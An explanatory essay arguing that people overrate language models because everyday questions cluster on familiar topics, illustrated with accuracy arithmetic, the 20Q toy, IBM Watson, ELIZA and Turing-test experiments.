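# Why everyday questions make language models look more capable than they are

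## The argument and its four premises

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to reply to what a person types. Most people know them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and judge them by trying one out. According to one argument, this leads people to overrate the models, because the questions they usually try are the ones the models handle best.

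Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a lentil soup recipe, a cover letter for an office job and the causes of the First World War. The web has thousands of pages on each, and all three replies are good. A botanist then asks the same chatbot which of two little-studied mosses keeps its spore capsules through the winter. Perhaps two papers mention this. The reply sounds just as confident, but the botanist, who has handled both plants, sees that it is wrong. The first user concludes that the chatbot knows about almost everything, while the botanist doubts it.

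The argument that connects these two experiences has four premises:

1. Everyday questions cluster on familiar matters, the subjects and tasks that many people write about.
2. The system answers questions on familiar matters better than it answers others.
3. A non-expert seldom asks the other kind of question, and misses most of the errors that do occur.
4. From the good answers the person infers a general ability, one that extends to questions they never asked.

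If all four premises are true, the user overestimates the system. Each is a factual claim that could be false even if the others are true. If ordinary users ask many unusual questions, they will find the weak spots themselves. If the system is as good on obscure subjects as on common ones, their favourable impression is correct. If they conclude only that the chatbot is good at recipes and letters, they have not made a mistake.

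The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a version of the argument in June 2022, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for *The Economist*. Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, had asked nonsense questions of GPT-3, then among the best language models. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge made its second trip across Egypt, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter wrote that most people don't probe like this. They throw "easy slow pitches", questions with answers in publicly available text, and when GPT-3 answers them correctly, they come to believe that it is thinking. Any adult can see that a date for the bridge's trip is absurd, so Hofstadter's examples bear on what people ask but hardly on what they can check. Later models apparently handled the essay's examples correctly, and a forum post, *Douglas Hofstadter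 changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, drew attention to a 2023 interview in which Hofstadter took a different view of such systems.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put more weight on how developers train the models. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that people's questions are "very similar to each other", so developers can collect data on perhaps 80% of them (an offhand figure) and fine-tune the model, or train it further, on those. The rest form a long tail of many kinds of question that people seldom ask but that together make up a large share. LeCun argued that no developer could cover the whole tail, and that the result is "a giant lookup table". In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he said that a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" when someone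 asks a version of a question that the training missed.

Part of LeCun's objection is that this extra training is expensive, because experts must write the answers. Expense is less of a problem in programming and mathematics. LeCun notes in the same conversation that developers can run programs and check proofs, so a system can rate its own attempts without waiting for a person.

### Familiar, rare and novel questions

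A familiar question is one whose subject and form both occur often in the text a system learned from. A rare question, such as the botanist's question about mosses, has an answer that is written down in only a few places. A novel question, such as whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true, has an answer that nobody has written down, as far as anyone knows. "Unfamiliar" here covers both rare and novel questions.

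The cover letter shows why the definition includes both subject and form. Nobody has written that exact letter before, but the request is familiar because many letters like it exist. An unusual form can also make a question on a common subject unfamiliar. LeCun mentioned in the 2024 interview that people had taken a question a model answered well, translated a few of its words into another language, and got nonsense back.

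A question's familiarity is different from its difficulty. A hard physics problem is familiar if it appears in every textbook. A question about a village library's opening hours in 1962 is unfamiliar, but anyone with the old notice could answer it easily.

Rare and novel questions call for different abilities. A chatbot that searches the web can in principle look up the answer to a rare question, although *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions in many languages and cultures, found that search helped unevenly on little-documented cultural facts. No source contains the answer to a novel question, so the system has to work it out. A system could be poor at recalling obscure facts and good at working out new results, or the reverse, and a single score for "hard questions" would not show which.

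*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence for premise 2. The researchers asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions. Of the questions the models attempted, they got 57.4% of the specialist ones wrong and 34.0% of the general ones. The gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points for every model. Its direction fits the premise, but its size is hard to interpret. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions, which appear often on the web. Both error rates also include versions of the questions from which the researchers had removed a key detail.

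### How the question mix sets the score

The share of good answers a person meets depends on how well the system does on each kind of question and on how often the person asks each kind. The second of these is the person's question mix, which statisticians call the query distribution. Apparent accuracy is a sum over the kinds of question:

apparent accuracy = sum over all kinds of (share of questions of that kind × accuracy on that kind)

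Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the same sum question by question, as Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)). Here p(x) is question x's share of all questions asked, f(x) is the model's answer, and t is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise.

An invented example shows how much the mix can do. The numbers below are for illustration and describe no real system.

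| Kind of question | System's accuracy | Lay user's mix | Specialist's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 97% | 95% | 40% |
| Unfamiliar | 50% | 5% | 60% |
| Apparent accuracy | | 94.7% | 68.8% |

For the lay user, the sum is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9465. For the specialist, it is 0.40 × 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.688. The lay user would call the system excellent and the specialist would call it unreliable, and both would be describing their own experience accurately.

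The gap between them is 25.9 points, which is the difference in how often they ask unfamiliar questions (55 points) multiplied by the difference in the system's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions (47 points). If either difference were zero, there would be no gap, so the argument depends on both premises 1 and 2.

Short trials make the problem worse. The chance that 20 questions from the lay user's mix include no unfamiliar one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that they include exactly one is about 38%, and in half of those cases the system will answer it correctly.

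The same arithmetic can also expose users to more error. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats a system's knowledge as points scattered along a line, with the largest errors in the middle of wide gaps between points. A user whose tasks fall evenly along the line will land in wide gaps more often than in narrow ones because wide gaps take up more of the line. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span length weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users whose tasks are spread evenly therefore meet more error than a simple average over the gaps would suggest.

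That is the opposite of the argument's claim about lay users, and the disagreement comes entirely from the mix of questions each assumes. Gans assumes that tasks are spread evenly, while under premise 1 everyday questions fall close to the points where the system's knowledge is dense. Gans also observes that the same competence can look better or worse depending on which of these two ways an evaluator picks the tasks. Only records of what people ask can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

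### Not asking and not being able to check

Premise 3 claims both that the lay user did not ask the unfamiliar questions and that the lay user could not check many of the answers they received. These two claims are easy to confuse.

In the invented example, the system gets 5.35% of the lay user's questions wrong. If that user notices only 30% of errors, about 1.6% of answers look wrong to them, and they have about a 72% chance of noticing no errors in 20 answers. A specialist who catches every error finds 31.2% of answers wrong, about 19 times the lay user's rate. The difference in question mix accounts for a factor of nearly six, and the difference in ability to check answers for a little over three.

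In this example, familiar questions account for more than half of the lay user's errors (2.85 points out of 5.35). The system does much better on these questions, but the user asks so many of them that the few failures add up. Borrowing a specialist's list of hard questions would therefore solve only part of the problem, since the user would still need the specialist to mark the answers.

Several studies suggest that people cannot rely on an answer's wording to tell whether it is wrong. Sadi and colleagues found that the models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a difference too small for a reader to sort good answers from bad. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators became worse at spotting errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

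*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), for example, compared model output with the official memoranda that explain Romanian bills. One model, Claude Haiku, found many of the right kinds of argument and used the proper terms and layout, but did much worse on facts. Its errors included invented article numbers and wrong dates, which only a reader who knew the legislation was likely to catch.

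Users can't easily discover a pattern in such errors because, as *MSQA* points out, they get individual answers and no table of accuracy. Asking again is a poor substitute for one, because a model with no stable knowledge of a fact will sometimes produce the right answer by chance, and a user may take that answer as proof that the model had the knowledge all along.

A domain expert is better placed to ask unusual questions and to check the answers, because they know the field well. The experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) chose questions to test particular abilities of a system that answers scholarly questions. Some worried that the system could invent believable claims that would mislead readers, especially the general public. Yet most of the experts did not check whether its citations were accurate, so people who are able to check an answer may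 still not do so.

### What a run of good answers shows

Premise 4 concerns the step from a good record to a general conclusion. When the record is perfect, statisticians can use the rule of three: after n questions without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. If a system fails on each question with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in n questions is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

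Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. They advised using it when n is above 30. A hundred good answers in a row put the failure rate below about 3%. For twenty good answers the rule is only a rough approximation, and the better, exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 14%.

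The bound holds only for the question mix that produced the record. A second invented system never fails on familiar questions and always fails on unfamiliar ones. If 1% of a user's questions are unfamiliar, the chance of 300 good answers in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A user with that record could conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below 1%, which would be about right for that user's own questions. But the same system would fail on 60% of the questions asked by the specialist from the earlier example, because 60% of them are unfamiliar. More questions from the first user's mix would tighten the estimate for that user but do little to estimate the specialist's failure rate.

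The rule also assumes that the user notices every failure. If a user catches 30% of errors and sees none in 300 answers, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3.3%, instead of 1%.

People who expect good answers on one subject to carry over to others are following a habit that works fairly well with other people. A colleague who clearly explains the causes of the First World War has probably read a lot of history, and is worth asking about the revolutions of 1848. In *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) notes that in humans one skill can often predict ability at similar skills, whereas AI systems excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones.

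Vafa and colleagues measured this habit in experiments and call it the human generalization function, the rule by which a person who has seen a model answer one question changes their belief about how it will answer another. They also point out that these beliefs change the mix of questions, since people give a system the tasks they expect it to do well. Suppose the lay user of the first example, encouraged by early success, lets unfamiliar questions rise from 5% of the mix to 20%. Accuracy falls from 94.7% to 87.6%, so the system gets more than twice as many answers wrong. If the user still notices 30% of the wrong answers, fewer than 4% of all answers look wrong to them.

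## Guessing machines: 20Q, Akinator and Watson

In a guessing game, the question mix is the things that players think of and how often they think of each. 20Q is a tennis-ball-sized toy that plays Twenty Questions. The player thinks of an object and answers yes/no questions, and the toy then guesses the object, often correctly. Robin Burgener, a Canadian programmer, wrote the first version in 1988, put it on the web in the mid-1990s and worked with the toy company Radica on the handheld version. Its method is simple enough to follow by hand, so readers can see how much of its success comes from the machine and how much from the players' choices.

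### How 20Q finds an object

The program relies on a large table of objects and questions, which Burgener (2006) describes in the patent application *Artificial neural network guessing method and game*. Each cell holds a number, or weight. A positive weight means that players thinking of that object have tended to answer yes to that question, and a negative weight means that they have tended to answer no. Weights further from zero indicate a stronger link.

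The program usually starts by asking whether the object is an animal, a vegetable, a mineral or something else. It turns each answer into a number from 1 to 4, positive for agreement and negative for disagreement, and compares the number's sign with that of the question's weight for each object. If the signs match, it temporarily adds the answer to the weight, and if they differ, it subtracts. It then ranks the objects again. A yes to "Can it bite?" moves dog up the ranking and moves anything with a negative weight for biting down. Answers such as "depends" carry little information, so the program may ask several questions before it changes the ranking.

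To choose the next question, the program looks at the objects near the top of its ranking. For each question, it adds up the weights for yes and for no, and it picks the question with the smallest difference between the totals, because the answer will split the likely objects most evenly. If six animals lead the ranking, a question that fits three of them is ideal because the difference is zero, while a question unrelated to animals is useless because all six get the same answer. Occasionally, the program instead picks a question to confirm its leading candidate.

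This is why its questions can seem strange. The writer Kevin Kelly noted in *20Q* (2005) that the toy could identify a flying squirrel without asking whether it flies. In Scienceline's interview *Twenty Questions, Ten Million Synapses* (2006), Burgener said that people tend to settle on one object and try to prove or disprove it, whereas the program adjusts the chances of all its objects at once.

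An object that drops in the ranking can rise again, which helps when players give wrong or debatable answers. Burgener's example was a player who thinks of a horse but answers "vegetable" to the opening question. By the sixth or seventh question, the other answers have outweighed that one and the program asks whether the object has fur. A program that followed a decision tree would have discarded all animals after the first answer.

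The program learns its weights from players' games. After a correct guess, it raises the object's weights that agreed with the player's answers and lowers those that did not. After a wrong guess, the player types in the object, and the program links the answers to it. Burgener entered 20 questions about a cat in 1988, and nearly everything else came from other people's games.

Twenty yes/no answers can form 2^20, or 1,048,576, sequences, so twenty questions can separate about a million objects if each question splits the remaining objects in half. The web version had only about 10,000 objects, for which 14 questions are enough (2^14 = 16,384), and a list of 2,000 needs 11 (2^11 = 2,048). When some objects are much more popular than others, good questioning takes fewer questions on average. If popularity is proportional to 1/rank over 10,000 objects, the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is about 9.5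 bits, so the average could be as low as 9.5 to 10.5 questions.

The remaining questions allow for some mistakes. If a player may answer up to two of the twenty questions wrongly, each object can produce 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 different sequences of answers. That makes 422,000 sequences for 2,000 objects, which is within the million available, but 2.1 million for 10,000 objects, which is too many. Even with perfectly chosen questions, then, the game could allow for at most two wrong answers with 2,000 objects and one with 10,000.

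### Popular objects and the success rate

The handheld ran on a cheap 8-bit chip, so the table had to shrink. According to Kelly, the toy kept the 2,000 most popular of 10,000 objects and the 250,000 most useful of about 10 million connections. It could never guess the other 8,000 objects, yet Kelly reported that it succeeded more often than the web version because it had fewer objects to confuse with one another. Dropping four fifths of the objects can raise the success rate only if players seldom think of them.

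How seldom depends on how steeply popularity falls. The trade magazine ToyDirectory reported that the most common object, a carrot, came up about 1% of the time. (Burgener joked that the game should open with "Is it a carrot?", since it would astonish one player in a hundred.) Suppose that the popularity of the object at rank r is proportional to 1/r^a. The share of games that the top 2,000 objects cover is then

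coverage = (sum of 1/r^a for r from 1 to 2,000) / (sum of 1/r^a for r from 1 to 10,000)

For a = 1 this is 8.18/9.79, or about 84%. For a = 0.6 it is 50.3/97.6, or about 52%. The success rate cannot exceed the coverage, because the toy cannot name an object that is not in its table. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that the toy correctly guesses 95% of the objects in its table.

| Popularity falls as | Share of games for the top object | Games covered by the top 2,000 | Success rate |
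|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | 10.2% | 84% | 79% |
| 1/rank^0.6 | 1.0% | 52% | 49% |
| All objects equally popular | 0.01% | 20% | 19% |

The 1/rank^0.6 curve fits the figure for carrots, while the 1/rank curve overestimates how common carrots are by a factor of ten. But one figure is weak evidence for a whole curve.

Published success rates for 20Q vary almost as widely as those in the table. Kelly gave 73% for the web version and about 80% for the handheld against smart adults who "stick to objects". Scienceline gave 80% for 20 questions and 98% for 25, but didn't make clear which version it meant. ToyDirectory wrote that the handheld was right "almost 50% of the time". None of the three described a controlled test.

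All of these figures could be roughly right. If the people Kelly watched mostly thought of common things, and ToyDirectory's figure came from players who thought of a wider range of things, the same toy could score 80% with one group and 50% with the other. Generous scoring may also have raised some of the figures. Mental Floss' *How Electronic 20 Questions Games Work* (2008) counted "MP3 player" as a correct guess for an iPod.

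The mix of players and objects also changed over time. Burgener told Kelly that the web version was still learning, but that its success rate was not rising because it was getting new kinds of players and harder objects. Someone who looked only at the rate would have concluded that the program had stopped improving.

Players also determined which answers counted as correct. Scienceline reported that the table classed rabbits as rodents and dolphins as fish, because most players did. This helps the game, since the program has to predict what players will answer. But a zoologist who thinks of a rabbit and correctly answers that it is not a rodent pushes rabbit down the ranking. An expert can therefore get worse results than a lay player thinking of the same familiar object. Burgener proposed separate weights for different groups of players, since people of different religions, for example,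 may disagree about whether one can eat a pig.

Akinator, a web game that the French company Elokence launched around 2007, does something similar with real and fictional characters. Its algorithm is not public. For *A Mirror to Human Question Asking* (2023), Sasson and Kenett had a program play 4,000 games, giving the same answer to every question within a game, and collected 7,473 distinct questions. They also tested opening questions in two separate runs of 5,000 games, about a month apart. Three questions about YouTube opened 3,725 games in the first run and eight in the second. Sasson and Kenett thought Akinator might have changed as it learned from new games. They also suggested that some questions serve more to amuse or surprise the player than to narrow the search.

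### Watson and *Jeopardy!*

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show on which contestants hear a clue and name what it describes. In 2011 Watson beat two of the best human players. Its task was much more open than 20Q's, and IBM's papers describe the mix of questions in unusual detail.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) examined 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues for the word that indicates the type of answer, such as "country" or "film". It found 2,500 types, and the 200 most frequent covered less than half of the clues. *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering* (Chu-Carroll and Fan, 2011) reported 5,000 types, more than 60% of which occurred only once. It also reported that the top 200 types covered nearly 80% of questions in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research evaluation.

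Systems that did well on TREC questions did poorly on *Jeopardy!* questions. One system had the correct answer among its candidates for 72.1% of TREC questions but only 39.3% of *Jeopardy!* questions. Another, which Ferrucci and colleagues tested with little adaptation, correctly answered 45% of one year's TREC questions but fewer than 15% of the *Jeopardy!* questions. However, it had live web search only at TREC. Researchers could see the effect of a new question mix directly because they gave the same programs both sets.

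IBM therefore could not prepare answers in advance. IBM (2009) said in presentation notes that it did not try to anticipate all the questions and build databases of answers. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, according to Ferrucci and colleagues.

The subjects of the clues were much easier to predict than their form. Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues (2012) observed in *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* that the clues ranged over many fields but mostly concerned popular topics within them. In a sample of 3,500 questions, all but 4.53% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. With Wikipedia as its only source of text to search, Watson answered 59.0% of questions correctly. The team then added other sources and collected extra web material for the 300,000 most popular of Wikipedia's 3.5 million articles, reasoning that more text on Barack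 Obama would help more than text on Saskatchewan Highway 627. Together, the additions raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points.

Watson's accuracy had a ceiling, as the toy's did. Watson searched its sources for several hundred candidate answers, then used more than 100 techniques to analyse the clue and score the candidates. If the right answer was not among them, Watson could not give it. In the test with Wikipedia alone, the candidates included the right answer for 77.1% of questions, and Watson ranked it first in 76.5% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives the overall accuracy of 59.0%.

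Television viewers did not see all of Watson's failures, because a contestant who is unsure can stay silent. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a system that can answer only 40% of questions correctly, but whose confidence scores always rank those questions above the rest. If it attempts only the half with the highest scores, 80% of its answers will be right. Human champions also benefit from staying silent when unsure. Typical winners answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right.

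The match led some premedical students to wonder whether medical school still made sense, and some doctors to predict that Watson would soon replace them. A physician who helped train Watson for medicine described these reactions in slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency.

### Watson in medicine

Watson's medical training began with another quiz. The NIST slides list 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, an American College of Physicians competition, such as which gene's mutations cause a certain disease. These questions have short, definite answers, much like those on the show. Patient records, by contrast, contained inconsistent abbreviations, misspellings, text that doctors had copied from one note to the next, and problem lists that contradicted each other. The team also had to find a way to represent symptoms that change over time.

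Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, tested a medical version of Watson on 500 multiple-choice questions like those medical students use to prepare for exams. Many of the questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or a treatment. Watson got 42.0% right, compared with 30.6% for a simple text search and 19.8% expected from guessing. The researchers' new system, WatsonPaths, got 48.0% by breaking each case into smaller questions, putting them to Watson and combining the answers.

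Lally and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the structure of the questions. A single document usually contains the answer to a quiz clue, and the main task is to find it. A patient's case may require facts from several documents, and one symptom may rule out the disease that the others suggest. Case descriptions also include irrelevant details, which could lower Watson's score for the right answer. Watson did well on short diagnostic questions in which one phrase pointed strongly to the disease.

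The exam questions required more reasoning than the quiz clues and covered different subjects, so the 42.0% doesn't simply show that Watson knew less about medicine. It still shows that the inference in premise 4 can fail, because success on the show was a poor guide to success on medical cases, even ones from textbook-style exams rather than real patients.

Lally and colleagues describe an older example in which the kind of task stayed the same. In 1972, a program for diagnosing abdominal pain did about as well as experienced doctors at the Leeds hospital where it was built, but it did not adapt successfully to other hospitals or regions.

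IBM's work on medicine required a lot of manual effort. Progress was slow because each new version had to be tested on new questions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. IBM also sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that these recommendations came entirely from training and not from the system's own insights into the medical data. IBM had published no scientific papers on how the product affected doctors and patients. The Watson name encouraged people to associate the product with the quiz champion, although winning a quiz was little evidence that it could recommend cancer treatments well.

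### Cold reading: a different explanation

Baldur Bjarnason, writing on the website Software Crisis, has another explanation for why people find chatbots intelligent. Bjarnason compares chatbots with psychics who use cold reading, a technique for seeming to know a stranger's secrets.

The psychic's audience mostly wants to believe, and the psychic may have researched some of its members. The psychic makes a statement that sounds personal but is true of many people, sees who reacts, and continues with more statements of that kind. "You tend to be hard on yourself" seems accurate to almost everyone. Psychologists call this a Forer or Barnum statement. Other statements combine a trait with its opposite, such as "You are calm, but you can get very angry if provoked." If the psychic makes many guesses quickly, the person tends to remember the one that was right.

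Bjarnason argues that something similar happens with chatbots by accident. Enthusiasts are the most likely to keep using them, publicity leads them to expect intelligence, and they can excuse errors with words such as "hallucination". They then mistake merely probable replies for thoughtful responses to their own situation. Bjarnason suspects that training strengthens the effect. Developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its replies, and raters who lack specialist knowledge or time to check facts tend to reward a convincing tone.

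A psychic relies on the listener to complete a vague statement, much as people did with the replies of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Unusual questions won't necessarily expose the trick, because a sufficiently vague answer fits them too. 20Q works differently because it has to name a particular object, and a player who was thinking of a bicycle will not accept "carrot". The two mechanisms overlap only when the player accepts a close answer, as with the iPod and the MP3 player.

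The comparison between chatbots and psychics fits poorly when answers are specific and easy to check. Two people at a psychic's show could swap readings and both remain impressed, but if one person asked a chatbot for a soup recipe and another asked for a cover letter, both would notice at once if their replies were swapped. Likewise, whether a chatbot's computer program runs doesn't depend on what the user hopes.

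Bjarnason also says that most users take the first answer, or rephrase the request until they get what they want, and leave without falling for the effect. Cold reading can't explain why these users find the answers useful. A system could perform many tasks well without having a mind, but Bjarnason allows only that the industry has accidentally created a new kind of mind or that the intelligence is an illusion in the user's mind. The essay reports no experiment that would distinguish such an illusion from good performance without a mind.

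It is more convincing for requests such as personal advice or comments on a draft, where one reply would suit many people and there is no outside test of whether it is right. Even there, it is only about how users judge the answers, while the argument about familiar questions is also about which questions they ask.

### Choosing from a list and composing an answer

20Q shows that a machine can impress most players while covering only a small part of what they could have chosen, but in other respects it is a poor analogy for a language model. The toy can only guess one of its 2,000 objects, so it fails whenever a player thinks of something else, and anyone with the list could tell in advance which objects it would miss. LeCun's phrase "a giant lookup table" describes 20Q almost literally, but whether a language model behaves like one needs testing.

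A language model composes its reply piece by piece. If it chose each word from a vocabulary of 50,000, it could produce 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different 20-word replies. Nearly all would be nonsense, and the number does not measure how often the model is right, but it does mean that the model can produce answers that did not already exist anywhere. The coverage sum therefore cannot set an upper limit on a language model's accuracy on rare or novel questions. Researchers have to measure that accuracy by asking such questions.

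The games also leave out half of premise 3. A person playing 20Q knows the right answer from the start and so recognizes every wrong guess, whereas people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer.

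## Short conversations as tests of intelligence

Judges in the Turing test look for a chatbot's weak spots, which someone asking for a recipe has no reason to do. The test therefore provides evidence about what people ask when they are trying to expose a machine, and whether those questions work.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as the imitation game. He based it on a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in separate rooms and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this better-known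 figure is not part of his criterion.

In the Turing test, the interrogator may raise any subject. In Hofstadter's 1981 dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, one character asks whether any questions at all are allowed, and another replies that this is "the whole idea". If the interrogator had to read from a list, a programmer could prepare an answer to each item. Follow-up questions make that much harder. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks a witness whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then tries a winter's day, which does scan. The witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, so the interrogator brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas. Turing likened this to an oral examination, which can show whether someone has only learnt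 a thing "parrot fashion", as Rapaport (2026) recalls in *Has AI Succeeded?*.

### How ELIZA keeps a conversation going

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. The program searches the user's sentence for keywords and applies a rule for the highest-ranked one. For "It seems that you hate me", the rule copies the words between "you" and "me" into a template to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" The program also changes "my" to "your", so it can repeat a user's remark about their boyfriend back to them. If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

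Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose.

ELIZA's method works while users talk about themselves, because their sentences supply the content, but it fails when they ask for something their message doesn't contain. If a user asks whether a boat is bigger than a teacup, ELIZA can only turn the question back on the user or ask why they want to know. One such reply may pass as a therapist's habit, but a judge who repeats the question will soon see that ELIZA can't answer it. Weizenbaum called the experiment a "striking form of Turing's test", according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), but most of ELIZA's users weren't trying to expose it.

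The organisers of the first Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest held in 1991, similarly protected the programs by restricting the conversations. Each program and each hidden human had a single topic, and judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile", according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The winning program, whose topic was whimsical conversation, misled judges partly by imitating typing errors, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Three judges mistook a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, one because the judge thought no human would know so much. Later contests loosened the rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that the programs of the following years were easy to detect with "not-very-subtle" questions.

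### Dennett's quick-probe assumption

A short conversation samples only a few abilities, so drawing conclusions about others requires some justification. In *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985 and later reprinted, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) attributes to Turing a "quick-probe assumption" that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.

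Dennett explains the idea with a mock test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that passes probably has thousands of other attractions, though the ones in the test don't by themselves make it great. The test stops working if a small town learns of it, hires some musicians, athletes and a cook, and rents a painting.

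Dennett's examples show how a narrow set of questions can have the same effect by accident. LUNAR, a program from the early 1970s, answered about 90% of the questions geologists asked it about moon rocks. Dennett suggested asking it whether moon rocks would make good ashtrays. Any geologist could answer that, but it isn't a question geologists ask a database.

Janet Kolodner built CYRUS at Yale to model the memory of Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state. When someone asked whether Vance's wife had ever met the wife of the Israeli prime minister, it inferred from stored facts about a state dinner that she had. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, CYRUS could not answer yes or no, although it answered many related questions perfectly. Decades before chatbots had a mass audience, Dennett concluded that it is hard to judge such a system's whole competence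 from a sample of its answers, and hard to avoid being too generous, which is the mistake described in premise 4.

PARRY was a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read interview transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients. Clinical interviews follow a fairly predictable course, and a paranoid patient has a reason to evade a question or change the subject, so the role hid the program's limitations.

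Dennett still thought the unrestricted test was severe enough. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a summary for an AI mailing list, summarizes his conclusion as "plenty strong if well used", with a warning that weakened versions were everywhere. Rapaport reports that Dennett later distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing". Most chatbot users hold friendly conversations. They could ask anything, but their own habits and needs limit their questions, and they may not notice that they are running a restricted test.

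### Levesque's crocodile

The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought free conversation was a poor test of intelligence because it rewarded evasion. In *On our best behaviour*, Levesque (2014) complained that programs in the Loebner contests relied on jokes, wordplay and emotional outbursts, and hardly ever gave a direct answer. He proposed asking plain questions that the programmers would not have expected, such as whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Presumably nobody had written down the answer at the time, but people can work it out because they know that crocodiles have short legs and steeplechase fences are high.

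A program could answer even this question correctly without using any information about legs or fences. It could search a large collection of text, find no report of a crocodile in a steeplechase, and answer no. The same program would also answer no for a gazelle, which could probably clear the fences.

Winograd schemas, which Levesque had proposed a few years earlier, block many such shortcuts. The original example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd in 1972, is a sentence about a city council that refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Because changing one word reverses the answer, a program that always picks the nearer noun, or the more common one, scores 50%. To do better, it needs some way of using the changed word. Schema writers also tried to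 avoid sentences in which one noun appears with the changed word more often than the other does.

The psychologist Robert French expected questions about human experience to be even more revealing. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) argued that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had experienced the world as humans do. The paper proposed questions about associations that people pick up without noticing, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers can tell at once that it is a bad name, without having been taught this.

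### What the interrogators asked

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested language models in the three-party form of Turing's game (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with two witnesses, a human and an AI system, who both tried to seem human. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 workers recruited through the online platform Prolific, played 1,023 games. The median conversation with a witness had eight messages, so an interrogator typically sent each witness only about four.

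Some models received a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in an exploratory study. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human. If interrogators could not tell the AI system from the human, this share would be 50%. The last column comes from a later experiment with 205 other Prolific workers and 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. That experiment used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

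| AI system | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | |

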